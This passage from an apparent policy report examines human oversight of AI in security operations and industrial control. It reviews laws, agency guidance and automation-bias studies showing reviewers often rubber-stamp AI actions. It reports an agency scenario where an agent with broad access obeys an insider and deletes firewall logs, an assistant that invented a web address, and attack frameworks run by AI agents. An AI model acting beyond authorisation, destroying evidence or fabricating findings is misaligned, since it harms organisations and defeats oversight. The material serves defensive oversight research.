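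Installing a fix is the most disruptive type of action in the earlier table, and an AI agent that did so on such a system without authorisation would put the company in breach. The standard doesn't explicitly require separate authorisation for each change, so a company could try to authorise a class of fixes in advance, though an auditor might object. The rule may not cover isolation, the usual means of containment, because cutting off a machine's traffic elsewhere on the network doesn't change the machine's own software or settings.

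For many of these systems, the same standards require a company either to limit the number of failed log-ins or to have the system raise an alert after a set number. The company can therefore have a person respond to the alert instead of locking the account automatically, which makes sense in a control room, where a locked account could keep an operator out during an emergency.

In 2009, the year after the Hatch shutdown, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a separate rule requiring nuclear plants to evaluate changes to protected digital equipment before making them. The rule covers the equipment that a plant's own analysis identifies as needing protection. It would have helped at Hatch only if that analysis had included the office computer, which would have required someone to notice the computer's connection to the control system.

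### Advice on AI in operational technology

The OT guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies published in December 2025 for critical infrastructure owners and operators goes further than any of these laws. Following it is voluntary, according to its disclaimer, but it could gain some legal weight if a court, regulator or insurer uses it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

The agencies hold humans ultimately responsible for physical safety. They advise operators to limit active AI control of operational technology (OT) without a human in the loop, both for safety and because the AI may be too slow for the process. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

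The human role depends on what the AI does. If it only makes recommendations, such as when to service a generator, staff can put them through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If it influences the controls directly, the agencies urge caution because a problem can escalate before operators notice. If it rewrites control logic, operators should build in points where a human must step in, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees. Every AI-enabled process should also be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control.

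Isolating the pump workstation does not fit neatly into any of these cases. The software does not change the pump's controls, but it stops the operators from seeing them. The guidance mentions autonomous defence of both office systems and OT, but it does so when describing the business networks above the plant's own control layers. Given the concern for physical safety, a cautious operator would treat the isolation as active control and require approval.

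The agencies acknowledge that oversight can burden the people who do it. False alarms from AI distract operators and increase their mental load, which can lead to further human error. Staff who depend on AI can miss whatever it misses, and can lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The agencies also say that keeping a human in the loop helps maintain those skills. This is only partly convincing, because approving an AI's recommendations doesn't give staff the same practice as running a plant by hand.

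The agencies recommend that operators learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. Operators should also know how the system's false positives compare with the base rate of real events, a calculation Axelsson made for intrusion detectors. In a fictional planning example, the agencies require that false alarms be rare and come with enough context to act on.

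Contributors to the guidance include Darktrace, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security tools. These companies have an interest in rules that allow the use of AI, which makes the call for limits on AI more notable.

### Advice on AI agents

Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain released joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), is for governments, infrastructure operators and industry, including the developers and vendors of agents. It mainly covers agents built on LLMs and, like the OT guidance, is advisory.

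The guidance generally recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Its more detailed advice depends on the action. Organisations should classify each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and how easily they can reverse it, and an agent should not carry out a high-impact action without prior human approval. Examples of where to require approval include system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records.

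The agencies also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. Otherwise an agent that wrongly judged a server unimportant would also conclude that it could isolate the server without asking. In uncertain situations, agents should stop by default and refer the matter to a person.

In one of the document's scenarios, a company gives an agent broad access so that it can install security fixes. A malicious insider asks it to apply a fix to every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it, which would protect the evidence investigators need to establish who was responsible.

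The guidance is less clear about containment. Cutting off one laptop is easy to reverse and affects one user, so an organisation could reasonably class it as low-risk. Isolating a customer-facing server would need approval. Blackpoint's agent contains Microsoft 365 and Google accounts on its own, which would be consistent with the guidance only where the customer had judged that action to be low-impact. An executive's account might not qualify. A simple rule that locks accounts after ten wrong passwords is outside the guidance's main scope, even though it also locks the user out.

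The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recognise that people may struggle to supervise agents. Agents can work faster than humans can monitor them, and their logs are large, repetitive and hard to search for anything meaningful. Yet the agencies recommend monitoring all of an agent's operations, including its internal processes, which produces more material to review. They suggest combining automated log analysis with human review, so reviewers would partly depend on another automated system to select what they examine.

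### How fast, how competent and how well informed

The laws and guidance give only partial answers about the person doing the overseeing.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Time allowed | Competence | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding from December 2027 for listed uses | No figure | "Necessary" competence, training and authority | The system's abilities, limits and output |
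| NIS2 | Binding through national law | 24 hours for a first report of a significant incident | Training for managers | Enough to assess risks and security practices |
| US grid standards | Binding | No figure for authorising a change | Security training for staff with access | Which security controls a change could affect |
| OT guidance | Voluntary | No figure | Able to check AI output by other means | Failure states and false positives |
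| AI agent guidance | Voluntary | Approval before high-impact actions, with no figure | General AI literacy | Logs of the agent's actions and reasoning |

The 24-hour deadline in NIS2 is for notifying the authorities, not for stopping the damage. Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 lasted 25 minutes, so a company could meet the deadline even if nobody intervened in time. A single response time for all organisations would make little sense, since a pump may need attention within seconds and a payroll server within hours. But a law could require each organisation to set its own limit and show in drills that staff can meet it. Article 14's requirement for "effective" oversight might eventually lead to this if the standards define effectiveness by measured response times.

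The laws and guidance also leave open what counts as competence. Someone overseeing an automated system that controls pumps needs to understand both the pumps and the system's confidence scores, but a certificate in AI literacy or experience as a pump operator may cover only one of these. The OT guidance comes closest to a usable test, because an organisation can observe whether an operator can check a reading with a second sensor. The binding texts contain nothing as specific, and the 2026 change to the AI Act's literacy duty made it easier to satisfy with a training course that participants don't have to pass.

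The largest omission concerns local circumstances. None of the five texts specifically requires an organisation to give the overseer its calendar of planned work. Article 14 requires overseers to understand the AI system, but in the migration scenario an operator could have understood the detector perfectly and still approved the isolation without knowing that colleagues were moving files that night. The OT guidance treats the context operators bring as valuable, but an operator at an outsourced SOC may have none.

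## How review becomes a formality

An operator with the right training, authority and information can still approve an action without checking it. This habit forms because the software is usually right, so most unchecked approvals do no harm. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in process plants and aircraft. She noted that engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly.

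### Why people stop checking

Suppose software is right about 99% of the alerts it closes as harmless, and an analyst needs ten minutes to check each one. Even an analyst who never misses a mistake will work for nearly 17 hours, on average, to find one. Analysts come to expect each check to find nothing, and the queue grows while they do it.

Checking a verdict is worthwhile when the probability that it is wrong, multiplied by the probability that a check reveals the mistake and by the loss that catching it prevents, is greater than the cost of the check. If 1% of verdicts are wrong, a check reveals half of the mistakes, and each check costs £5 of an analyst's time, checking is worthwhile only if catching a mistake prevents a loss of more than £1,000. If the vendor then cuts the error rate to 0.1%, that figure rises to £10,000. A more accurate tool makes each check worth less, so an analyst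 who skips some checks may be acting sensibly. But the analyst spends the time immediately, while the organisation bears the loss, perhaps months later, so analysts have reason to skip more checks than the organisation would want.

A reviewer's chance of catching a mistake tends to fall over time. Bainbridge cites research which found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

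Analysts' skills also fade without practice. They learn to investigate mainly by doing the work and seeing the results, and they recall what they know more easily if they use it often. An analyst who hasn't investigated a stolen password by hand for a year has less to compare the software's verdict with. Bainbridge feared that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A SOC may have the same problem when its senior analysts leave and everyone else has learned triage with the tool already in place.

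These effects can cancel much of the benefit of a better tool. If a tool's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, but the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 20%, uncaught errors fall only from 1% of verdicts to 0.8%. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

### Wrong advice and missing alarms

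Psychologists distinguish two kinds of mistake that people make when they rely on software. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as agreeing to isolate a server during a planned migration. An error of omission is missing a problem because the software didn't flag it, such as an intrusion that the software closed as harmless.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes the classic experiment. Eighty student volunteers did a simulated flight task, half of them with a computer that monitored the systems and recommended decisions. The volunteers without the computer did better than those whose computer was very reliable but not perfect. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that the aided volunteers' response rates were far below those of volunteers who relied only on their instruments.

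Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions afterwards were also likely to "remember" signs they expected to see but that had not been there. An analyst who explains an approval a week later may sincerely describe evidence that never appeared on the screen, so investigators need a record of what the screen displayed.

Parasuraman, a co-author of the 2000 model of automation levels, reviewed this research with Dietrich Manzey in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They traced both kinds of error to attention. People with several tasks tend to neglect the one a machine seems to be handling. Both experts and beginners do this, and practice and instructions did not reliably prevent it.

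The two kinds of error need different remedies. In a later flight experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. Two-person crews made both kinds as often as people working alone. A reviewer who must approve every isolation can prevent only errors of commission, because nobody asks for approval when the software proposes nothing. Alberdi (2009) warned that the term "over-reliance" can mislead organisations into choosing training or new procedures, which don't address all the causes.

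### How well the findings apply to security analysts

Many participants in these experiments had little reason to care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine gave online workers unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did realistic tasks from their own work, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent.

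The largest recent experiment, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), also used online workers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the mistakes. Each person checked ten tables, and the results cover the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure.

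Half the participants had to supply the correct number whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the others, both wrong and correct, so they missed more errors but were no less accurate overall (68% compared with 66%). A security console that lets an analyst approve with one click but requires a written reason to refuse would encourage approval in the same way.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. People with favourable views of AI missed more errors than sceptics, though only 1,230 participants had answered the survey about their views. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted. That low figure may reflect difficulty rather than trust in AI, because nobody did the task without its suggestions.

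One result doesn't fit the account of habit above. Some participants saw three wrong figures at the start and others saw three correct ones, but both groups caught about the same number of errors afterwards. Ten tables may be too few for a habit to form, or people may not have noticed that the first three figures were wrong.

Evidence from security is scarcer. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gave security tasks to two focus groups of master's students, 11 without AI and 10 who could use any LLM. The LLM group did better on routine questions. For example, 88% correctly identified one legitimate email, compared with 18% of the other group. But on one hard question about defensive strategies, several members of the LLM group chose a wrong answer. Pekaric and colleagues warn of over-reliance, though they inferred it from the answers rather than measuring it directly.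 The results suggest a problem, but 21 students are too few to estimate its size well.

### Microsoft's trial with professional analysts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes the strongest experiment on security analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent he tested. The agent judges emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Bono recruited 167 analysts from outside the company and gave each a queue of 25 emails. Of these, 56 analysts saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and 52 worked without AI. The agent set the order of the emails for the other 59, who didn't know it existed.

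The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, which left no mistakes for analysts to catch. Bono therefore planted two mistakes in each queue, a malicious email that the agent had supposedly judged safe and a harmless one supposedly judged malicious, each with a plausible explanation. The table shows how often analysts reached the right answer.

| Agent's verdict | Actual email | Correct with the verdict visible | Correct without AI |
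|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted mistake) | 46% | 52% |
| Not malicious | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious | Malicious (planted mistake) | 54% | 83% |

The differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Analysts who saw a false all-clear missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those who worked alone. Bono emphasises that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, and they spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the group without AI. But each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, and with about 50 people in each group, the margin of error is nearly 20 percentage points, so the study could have missed a fairly large effect.

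Agreeing with the agent's all-clears usually helped. When the agent cleared 19 harmless emails and one attack, analysts who saw its verdicts misjudged about four fewer harmless emails and missed 0.29 more attacks on average. That is a net benefit unless a missed attack does more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm, which it may well do if the email steals an administrator's password.

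Bono concludes that analysts should not review the emails the agent clears, since they mostly agree with it. Microsoft's product already closes those emails without review. But even weak review catches some attacks. If the agent misses one attack in five and analysts see only the emails it calls malicious, they catch about 70% of all attacks. If they also reviewed the rest and did as well as in the trial, they would catch about 81%, but they would have to examine 25 emails instead of five. Whether to review the cleared emails depends on whether the extra 11 percentage points justify the analysts' time.

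### Earned trust or weak checking

High agreement is harder to interpret outside an experiment. Two doctoral researchers worked as analysts in a university SOC for 14 months and built an AI assistant that investigates alerts and drafts reports. Their study, *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, examines 108 alerts that six other analysts handled with the assistant during the last four of those months. The analysts reused some or all of the assistant's text in 91% of their final reports.

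The analysts accepted only some of what they reused. They kept the assistant's verdict in 67% of cases and its recommendation in 69%. In 34 cases they removed the action it had proposed, usually while keeping most of the investigation. The assistant was uncertain about 15 alerts caused by a kind of private network tunnel, but the analysts closed them as harmless because they knew that students often set up these tunnels. One analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and discovered that the assistant had invented it. This suggests that the analysts read the drafts and trusted some parts more than others.

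However, of the 36 assistant verdicts that analysts changed, they made 34 less serious and only two more serious. The published counts also imply that they kept all 38 of its "benign" verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, since most alerts are harmless. But the records would look the same if the assistant had wrongly cleared an intrusion and an analyst had agreed. In Microsoft's trial, seeing the agent's verdict did the most harm when the agent had wrongly cleared an intrusion.

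Nobody independently checked the assistant's accuracy, so the 91% figure doesn't show whether the analysts were right to trust the assistant. Analysts also chose which alerts to give it and may have avoided the difficult ones. The SOC could ask other analysts to reinvestigate a random sample without seeing the assistant's work. The sample would need to be large, because even if all 38 "benign" verdicts proved correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 8%. Ruling out an error rate above 1% would take around 300 verdicts, all correct.

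The analysts may also have been unusually careful. All had at least six months' experience, and they used an experimental tool at their own risk. The researchers wonder whether trust would change if management officially approved the tool. By the end, one analyst said of the assistant, "I don't work tickets without the Companion". Student analysts at this SOC stay only one or two years, so within a few years the team could consist mostly of people who have rarely investigated an alert by hand.

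### Habitual approval of AI agents' requests

An AI agent that asks permission before each action puts its user in much the same position as an analyst approving isolations. Most evidence on these requests comes from software development. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless.

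In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in finding that people do badly. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes stayed the same. Fatigue or habit might explain it, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

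Developers describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That would be a sensible way to ration attention, but people tend to overstate how careful they are.

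Some requests give even a careful reader too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of AI agents and file systems, gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The command looks routine, but the file can contain any code. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports in the study. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

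Reducing the number of approval requests doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action approved 40% of those seven. Another group first set rules for types of action, such as spending money or deleting things, and mostly chose "ask me". They received about 11 requests instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

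That comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because some of the strictest people had chosen "never" and so didn't receive those requests. Even counting automatic blocks and approvals, though, 60% of excessive actions went ahead in the group with rules. Some approvals were also reasonable. In the group that decided on everything, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but it did little harm. Without that action, the group's approval rate falls from 40% to 32%.

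### How oversight rules can make weak systems acceptable

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, argues that requiring human oversight can be harmful as well as ineffective. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies for government algorithms, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The policies still give officials a reason to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because a human supposedly corrects the mistakes. Officials can also blame that human when something goes wrong, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

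A vendor whose detector often isolates the wrong server could add an approval button instead of improving the detector. The customer could then truthfully tell its board, insurer and regulator that a person approves every isolation, even if that person refuses only one request in a thousand and never looks at the change calendar.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it for that decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal. Similarly, before treating its analysts' approval as a safeguard, a SOC would measure how many of the software's mistakes they catch. Where Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies, regulators could ask for that figure, since the article requires oversight to be effective.

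The comparison with government has limits. A court can decide cases without a risk score, but a SOC with thousands of alerts a day can't investigate them all by hand. Weak review also has some value, as the analysts who caught 54% of the planted attacks in Microsoft's trial show. These are good reasons to keep an imperfect detector and reviewer, but not to assume that the reviewer will catch all the detector's mistakes.

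### Judging first and planting mistakes

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects more than twenty remedies from research on automation. The paper doesn't test the remedies, but the experiments above give some idea of how well several might work.

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, so that its answer can't influence theirs. Microsoft's analysts without AI were in roughly this position. They caught 83% of the attacks that the agent had supposedly labelled safe, but also flagged 35% of the harmless emails. Among 20 emails the agent had cleared, such reviewers would disagree with its verdict about seven or eight times, and only about one disagreement in nine would involve a real attack. Somebody would then have to settle each disagreement, and might just accept the machine's answer.

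Judging an alert before seeing the software's recommendation takes as long as working without the software, so reviewers can't do it for every alert. It makes more sense for a few actions where a mistake would be expensive, such as isolating a customer-facing server, and for a random sample of the rest.

Another remedy is to plant mistakes and count how many of them reviewers catch. Microsoft and Anthropic both found weak review this way, and a SOC could do the same. An analyst who caught 10 of 20 planted mistakes in a month might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so the method suits teams better than individuals. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use such results for workplace surveillance.

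Planted mistakes are more clearly useful for measuring attention than for improving it. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants who saw three wrong figures at the start were no more careful afterwards. Nobody told them what they had missed, though, so tests with immediate feedback might work better. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if its failure rate were artificially raised. She cited a study in which operators made the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer only added to their work.

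Planted mistakes can make a reliable tool seem error-prone. If an analyst reviews 100 verdicts a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, a single planted mistake each day makes errors seem 11 times as common as they are. Managers can reduce this harm by telling staff about the tests and publishing the tool's real error rate. They also have to make sure that no answer to a test affects a live system. Anthropic changed only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command did not run it.

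### Rest, rotation and practice without the tool

In Anthropic's figures, testers refused dangerous commands more often at the start of a session, so shorter sessions could help. But even then they refused only about 17%, so shorter sessions alone would leave most of the problem unsolved. Adding a second reviewer may not help, since two-person crews in the flight experiment made as many errors as individuals.

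Rotation has a drawback, because an analyst who takes over in the middle of an incident needs time to understand it. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. If a SOC rotated analysts every hour, they could spend much of each session rebuilding their understanding, so it would do better to rotate those handling routine alerts than those handling a developing attack.

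Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator if that was impractical. A SOC could give each analyst a few random alerts per shift without the software's verdict. Comparing the analysts' answers with the software's would also reveal the software's mistakes, including false all-clears, which the university study had no way to find. Most random alerts are harmless, so analysts would also need staged attacks to practise investigating intrusions. These exercises should teach general methods of investigation, because nobody can rehearse every future attack.

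### Evidence that a reviewer can verify

Making evidence easier to check raises the chance of catching a mistake without taking more of the reviewer's time. The university's assistant at first reported its database search results as text. The analysts knew that an LLM can invent text, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. In the first month, the analysts completed only three alerts with the assistant. The researchers then had the software attach screenshots of the original sources, which the text-only model could not fabricate. Over the last four weeks of the study, the analysts used the assistant for 48% of the SOC's alerts.

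Greater use doesn't mean better checking, and a genuine screenshot can support a wrong conclusion. In one case, an alert linked to a page about known malware for background. The assistant looked up the malware and reported it as if it had been on the computer under investigation, though nothing connected the two. A genuine screenshot of that search would have made the false claim look better supported. The analyst still closed the alert as harmless.

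Beck and colleagues found that people usually caught mistakes they could see by comparing two numbers, but mostly missed those that required an understanding of the rules. This suggests that screenshots help most with the first kind. For the second, reviewers need to know what an action will affect and why the activity might be legitimate. In the migration scenario, a screenshot of the mass renaming would only have confirmed what the detector had got right. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have needed to see which services used the server and what work was planned for that night.

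## When waiting for a person costs more than acting

A reviewer needs time to read even clear evidence, and an intruder can use that time. A SOC may also receive more alerts than its staff can read. Hiring analysts helps with this volume but does little about the delay in reviewing each alert, since ten people can't read one alert in a tenth of the time. Delay is a reason to let software isolate machines and revoke credentials by itself, while volume is mostly a reason to let it sort and close alerts.

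### A rule for acting or waiting

The earlier threshold, C / (C + H), applies when the only choice is to isolate a machine or leave it alone. If a person can review the alert, the software can also wait for that person to decide. Let p again be the probability that the attack is real and C the cost of a wrongful action. Let D be the loss that acting now would prevent but acting after the review would not. Acting at once saves D if the attack is real and wastes C if it isn't, so it is worthwhile when

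p × D > (1 − p) × C

or equivalently when p is greater than C / (C + D).

D is smaller than H whenever a late response would still prevent some of the damage. In the earlier server example, C was £50,000 and H, the damage that isolation prevented, was £100,000, so the threshold was 33%. If isolation after a short review would still prevent £80,000 of that damage, D is £20,000, and the threshold for acting without the reviewer rises to 71%.

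The harm from a wrongful action can matter even more. For an office laptop, C might be 1 and D 50, in any unit the organisation likes, which gives a threshold of 1/51, or about 2%. For a server that controls a plant, C might be 500, because cutting it off can halt the process and a restart may take days. If D is still 50, the threshold rises to 500/550, or about 91%. Software should therefore isolate the laptop on a weak suspicion, but isolate the server only when it is nearly certain and otherwise leave the decision to a person.

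In the base-rate example, a typical alert had odds of about 1 to 100 of being real. Isolating the laptop makes sense at odds of 1 to 50, so the evidence only has to be twice as likely in an attack as in ordinary work. The lack of an entry in the change calendar was about that strong as evidence. Isolating the server requires odds of 10 to 1, so the evidence has to be a thousand times as likely in an attack.

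D may also be much larger for the server. If an intruder could wreck the plant's equipment within minutes, D might be 5,000, and the threshold would fall to 9%. So the rule doesn't always favour waiting in OT, and somebody who knows the process has to estimate C and D.

### If the review is wrong

The rule assumes that the later review is correct, but this matters less than it seems to when staff can undo the action. A reviewer who mistakes an attack for harmless work will release the machine if the software has isolated it, and leave it connected if not. Either way, the intruder has access to the machine after the review, so the mistake adds the same loss whether the software acted or waited, and does not change the threshold.

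The assumption matters a great deal if nobody reviews the action afterwards, because the choice is then between isolating the server with no review and waiting for a fallible one. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts wrongly cleared 12% of the attacks it had flagged and agreed with 54% of its planted false alarms. If reviewers of the server did equally badly, waiting for them during a real attack would cost £29,600 on average (the £20,000 lost during the review plus 12% of the other £80,000). If the alert was false, waiting would save an average of only £23,000 of the £50,000. The threshold for acting without them would fall from 71% to 44%.

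Judging emails is different from judging servers, so the 44% is only an illustration. But it shows that rubber-stamping strengthens the argument for automation, because there is little reason to wait for a review that corrects few mistakes.

### How fast intruders move

D depends on what an intruder can do during the review. CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time from an intruder's first foothold to their reaching another machine or gaining higher privileges. *Machine Speed is a lie* (Hutchins, 2026) cites CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report, which put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, after a steady fall since 2021. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and data theft could begin within four minutes. These figures come from a security vendor and cover only the intrusions it saw.

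The average time intruders take to spread isn't enough to work out how many a given response time would stop. As a rough model, suppose the average is 29 minutes and an intruder who hasn't yet spread is equally likely to do so in every minute. A team that always responded in five minutes would then be too late for about 16% of intruders, a team that took 29 minutes would be too late for 63%, and a team that took an hour would be too late for 87%.

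Under the same model, a reviewer who is available within minutes should look at the plant server before software acts, but can look at the laptop afterwards. Suppose D was 50 for both machines because a review took an hour, and a five-minute review reduces it to about 9. If the plant's process stops the moment the server goes offline, the server's C stays at 500 and its threshold rises from 91% to 98%, so there is even less reason to act first. The laptop's C falls along with D, because the owner gets the machine back after five minutes instead of an hour, and its threshold drops to about 1%.

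The 29 minutes have to cover much more than the analyst's reading time. Hutchins points out that in many organisations the SOC raises an incident and other departments then discuss the response, which can take days. If a company needs one minute to raise an alert, 10 to triage it, 40 to get approval from the server's owner and five to isolate the server, the whole process takes 56 minutes. Using AI to cut triage to one minute would reduce the total to 47 minutes, whereas, even without AI, authorising the SOC to isolate the server without asking the owner would reduce it to 16.

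Attackers have also become quick to exploit software flaws. The vendor Darktrace says its researchers saw attackers exploit one vulnerable cloud system less than 120 seconds after it went online. They also saw automated exploitation of React2Shell, the React flaw that Cloudflare was guarding against in December 2025, within days of its disclosure. One system attacked within two minutes doesn't establish a typical time, but the report is believable because scanning programs search the internet constantly.

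How long a company can test a fix depends on how soon attacks begin. If mass exploitation starts after a few days, the company has time for a short trial on a few machines, which could prevent some of the outages that hurried patching causes. If attackers start before a fix exists, as Darktrace says they often do, approving the fix faster can't help at first, and the company has to rely on other protections.

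### AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which AI agents look for ways into a network and try them. Their developers meant them for authorised security tests, but attackers now run them on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

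The agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than people working without them, adjust immediately after failed attempts, and cost little to run. They can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that private companies that track attackers also see an increase.

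"Marked" does not specify a size, and the agency had been more cautious three weeks earlier. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that when the agency launched its annual review on 3 November, officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered flaws, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements are compatible because attackers could be using AI much more often against old weaknesses, such as exposed passwords, without yet making much use of the new flaws.

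The frameworks affect both sides of the act-or-wait rule, and both effects favour acting at once. They work quickly, which makes D larger. They also try so many things that a detector can recognise them easily, which makes p higher for alerts that match the pattern. The NCSC warned that future frameworks may be stealthier, in which case p would fall again while D stayed high. Because the frameworks are cheap to run and can run continuously, they also generate more alerts, which adds to the problem of volume.

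### Five hundred hours of alerts a day

Fuchs reports 3,000 alerts a day. Investigating each one for ten minutes would take 500 hours a day, or more than 62 eight-hour shifts without breaks. Covering all seven days of the week with analysts who each work five would take about 88 people. Even at five minutes per alert, the work would take 250 hours a day.

Few organisations have nearly that many analysts. Two thirds of SOC teams in the SANS Institute's 2025 survey, cited by Fuchs, couldn't keep pace with their alerts, which is consistent with the large share that go uninvestigated. Outsourcing moves the work to a provider but doesn't reduce it. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, December 2026) reported that a rise in attacks had left some providers unable to take on new customers, although not everyone in the industry agreed that there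 was a shortage.

A team that tried to investigate every alert in order would soon fall behind. With 250 hours of staff time a day, it could investigate 1,500 of the 3,000 daily alerts, so the backlog would grow by 1,500 a day. After a week, a new alert would wait seven days for review. It is more sensible to drop some alerts, and a team that does so should compare using software with leaving alerts uninvestigated, rather than with careful human review.

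If a SOC's analysts caught 83% of the attacks they examined, as the analysts without AI did in Microsoft's trial, but opened only a random half of their alerts, they would catch about 42% of attacks. Software that examined every alert could make many more mistakes per alert and still catch more attacks. This comparison somewhat overstates the software's advantage, because teams usually open the alerts marked as most serious, and that half probably contains more than half of the attacks.

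The argument is much stronger for alerts that nobody would open. Software that catches even a third of the attacks among them is an improvement, provided that its false alarms don't take analysts away from alerts they would have read. In the act-or-wait rule, D becomes as large as H, because waiting for a review that never comes means never acting. For the £50,000 server, this lowers the threshold from 71% back to 33%. However, C may rise if nobody is there to notice and undo a wrongful isolation.

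Organisations create some of the alert volume themselves. Hutchins describes organisations that buy several security products, switch on every alert and send the results to the SOC, which then works through a backlog while a real intruder continues the attack. Switching off the least useful rules costs nothing and could save more hours than a new AI agent. But it is hard to know which rules are useless, and some noisy ones, such as the one triggered by drop-table sales, have to stay on.

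### Finding and fixing flaws without people

Defenders can also save time by fixing a weakness before an attacker finds it. The best-known test of whether software can do this alone is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA concluded in 2025. The finalists' systems searched real open-source software for flaws the organisers had planted and wrote fixes for them. The rules prohibited human help.

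Ghanem reports that the systems in DARPA's 2025 contest together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and produced accepted fixes for 68% of those they found. They also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws and fixed 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task. In an earlier DARPA contest, in 2016, machines had found, exploited and fixed flaws within seconds, also without human help. The 2025 contest extended this to software that people use.

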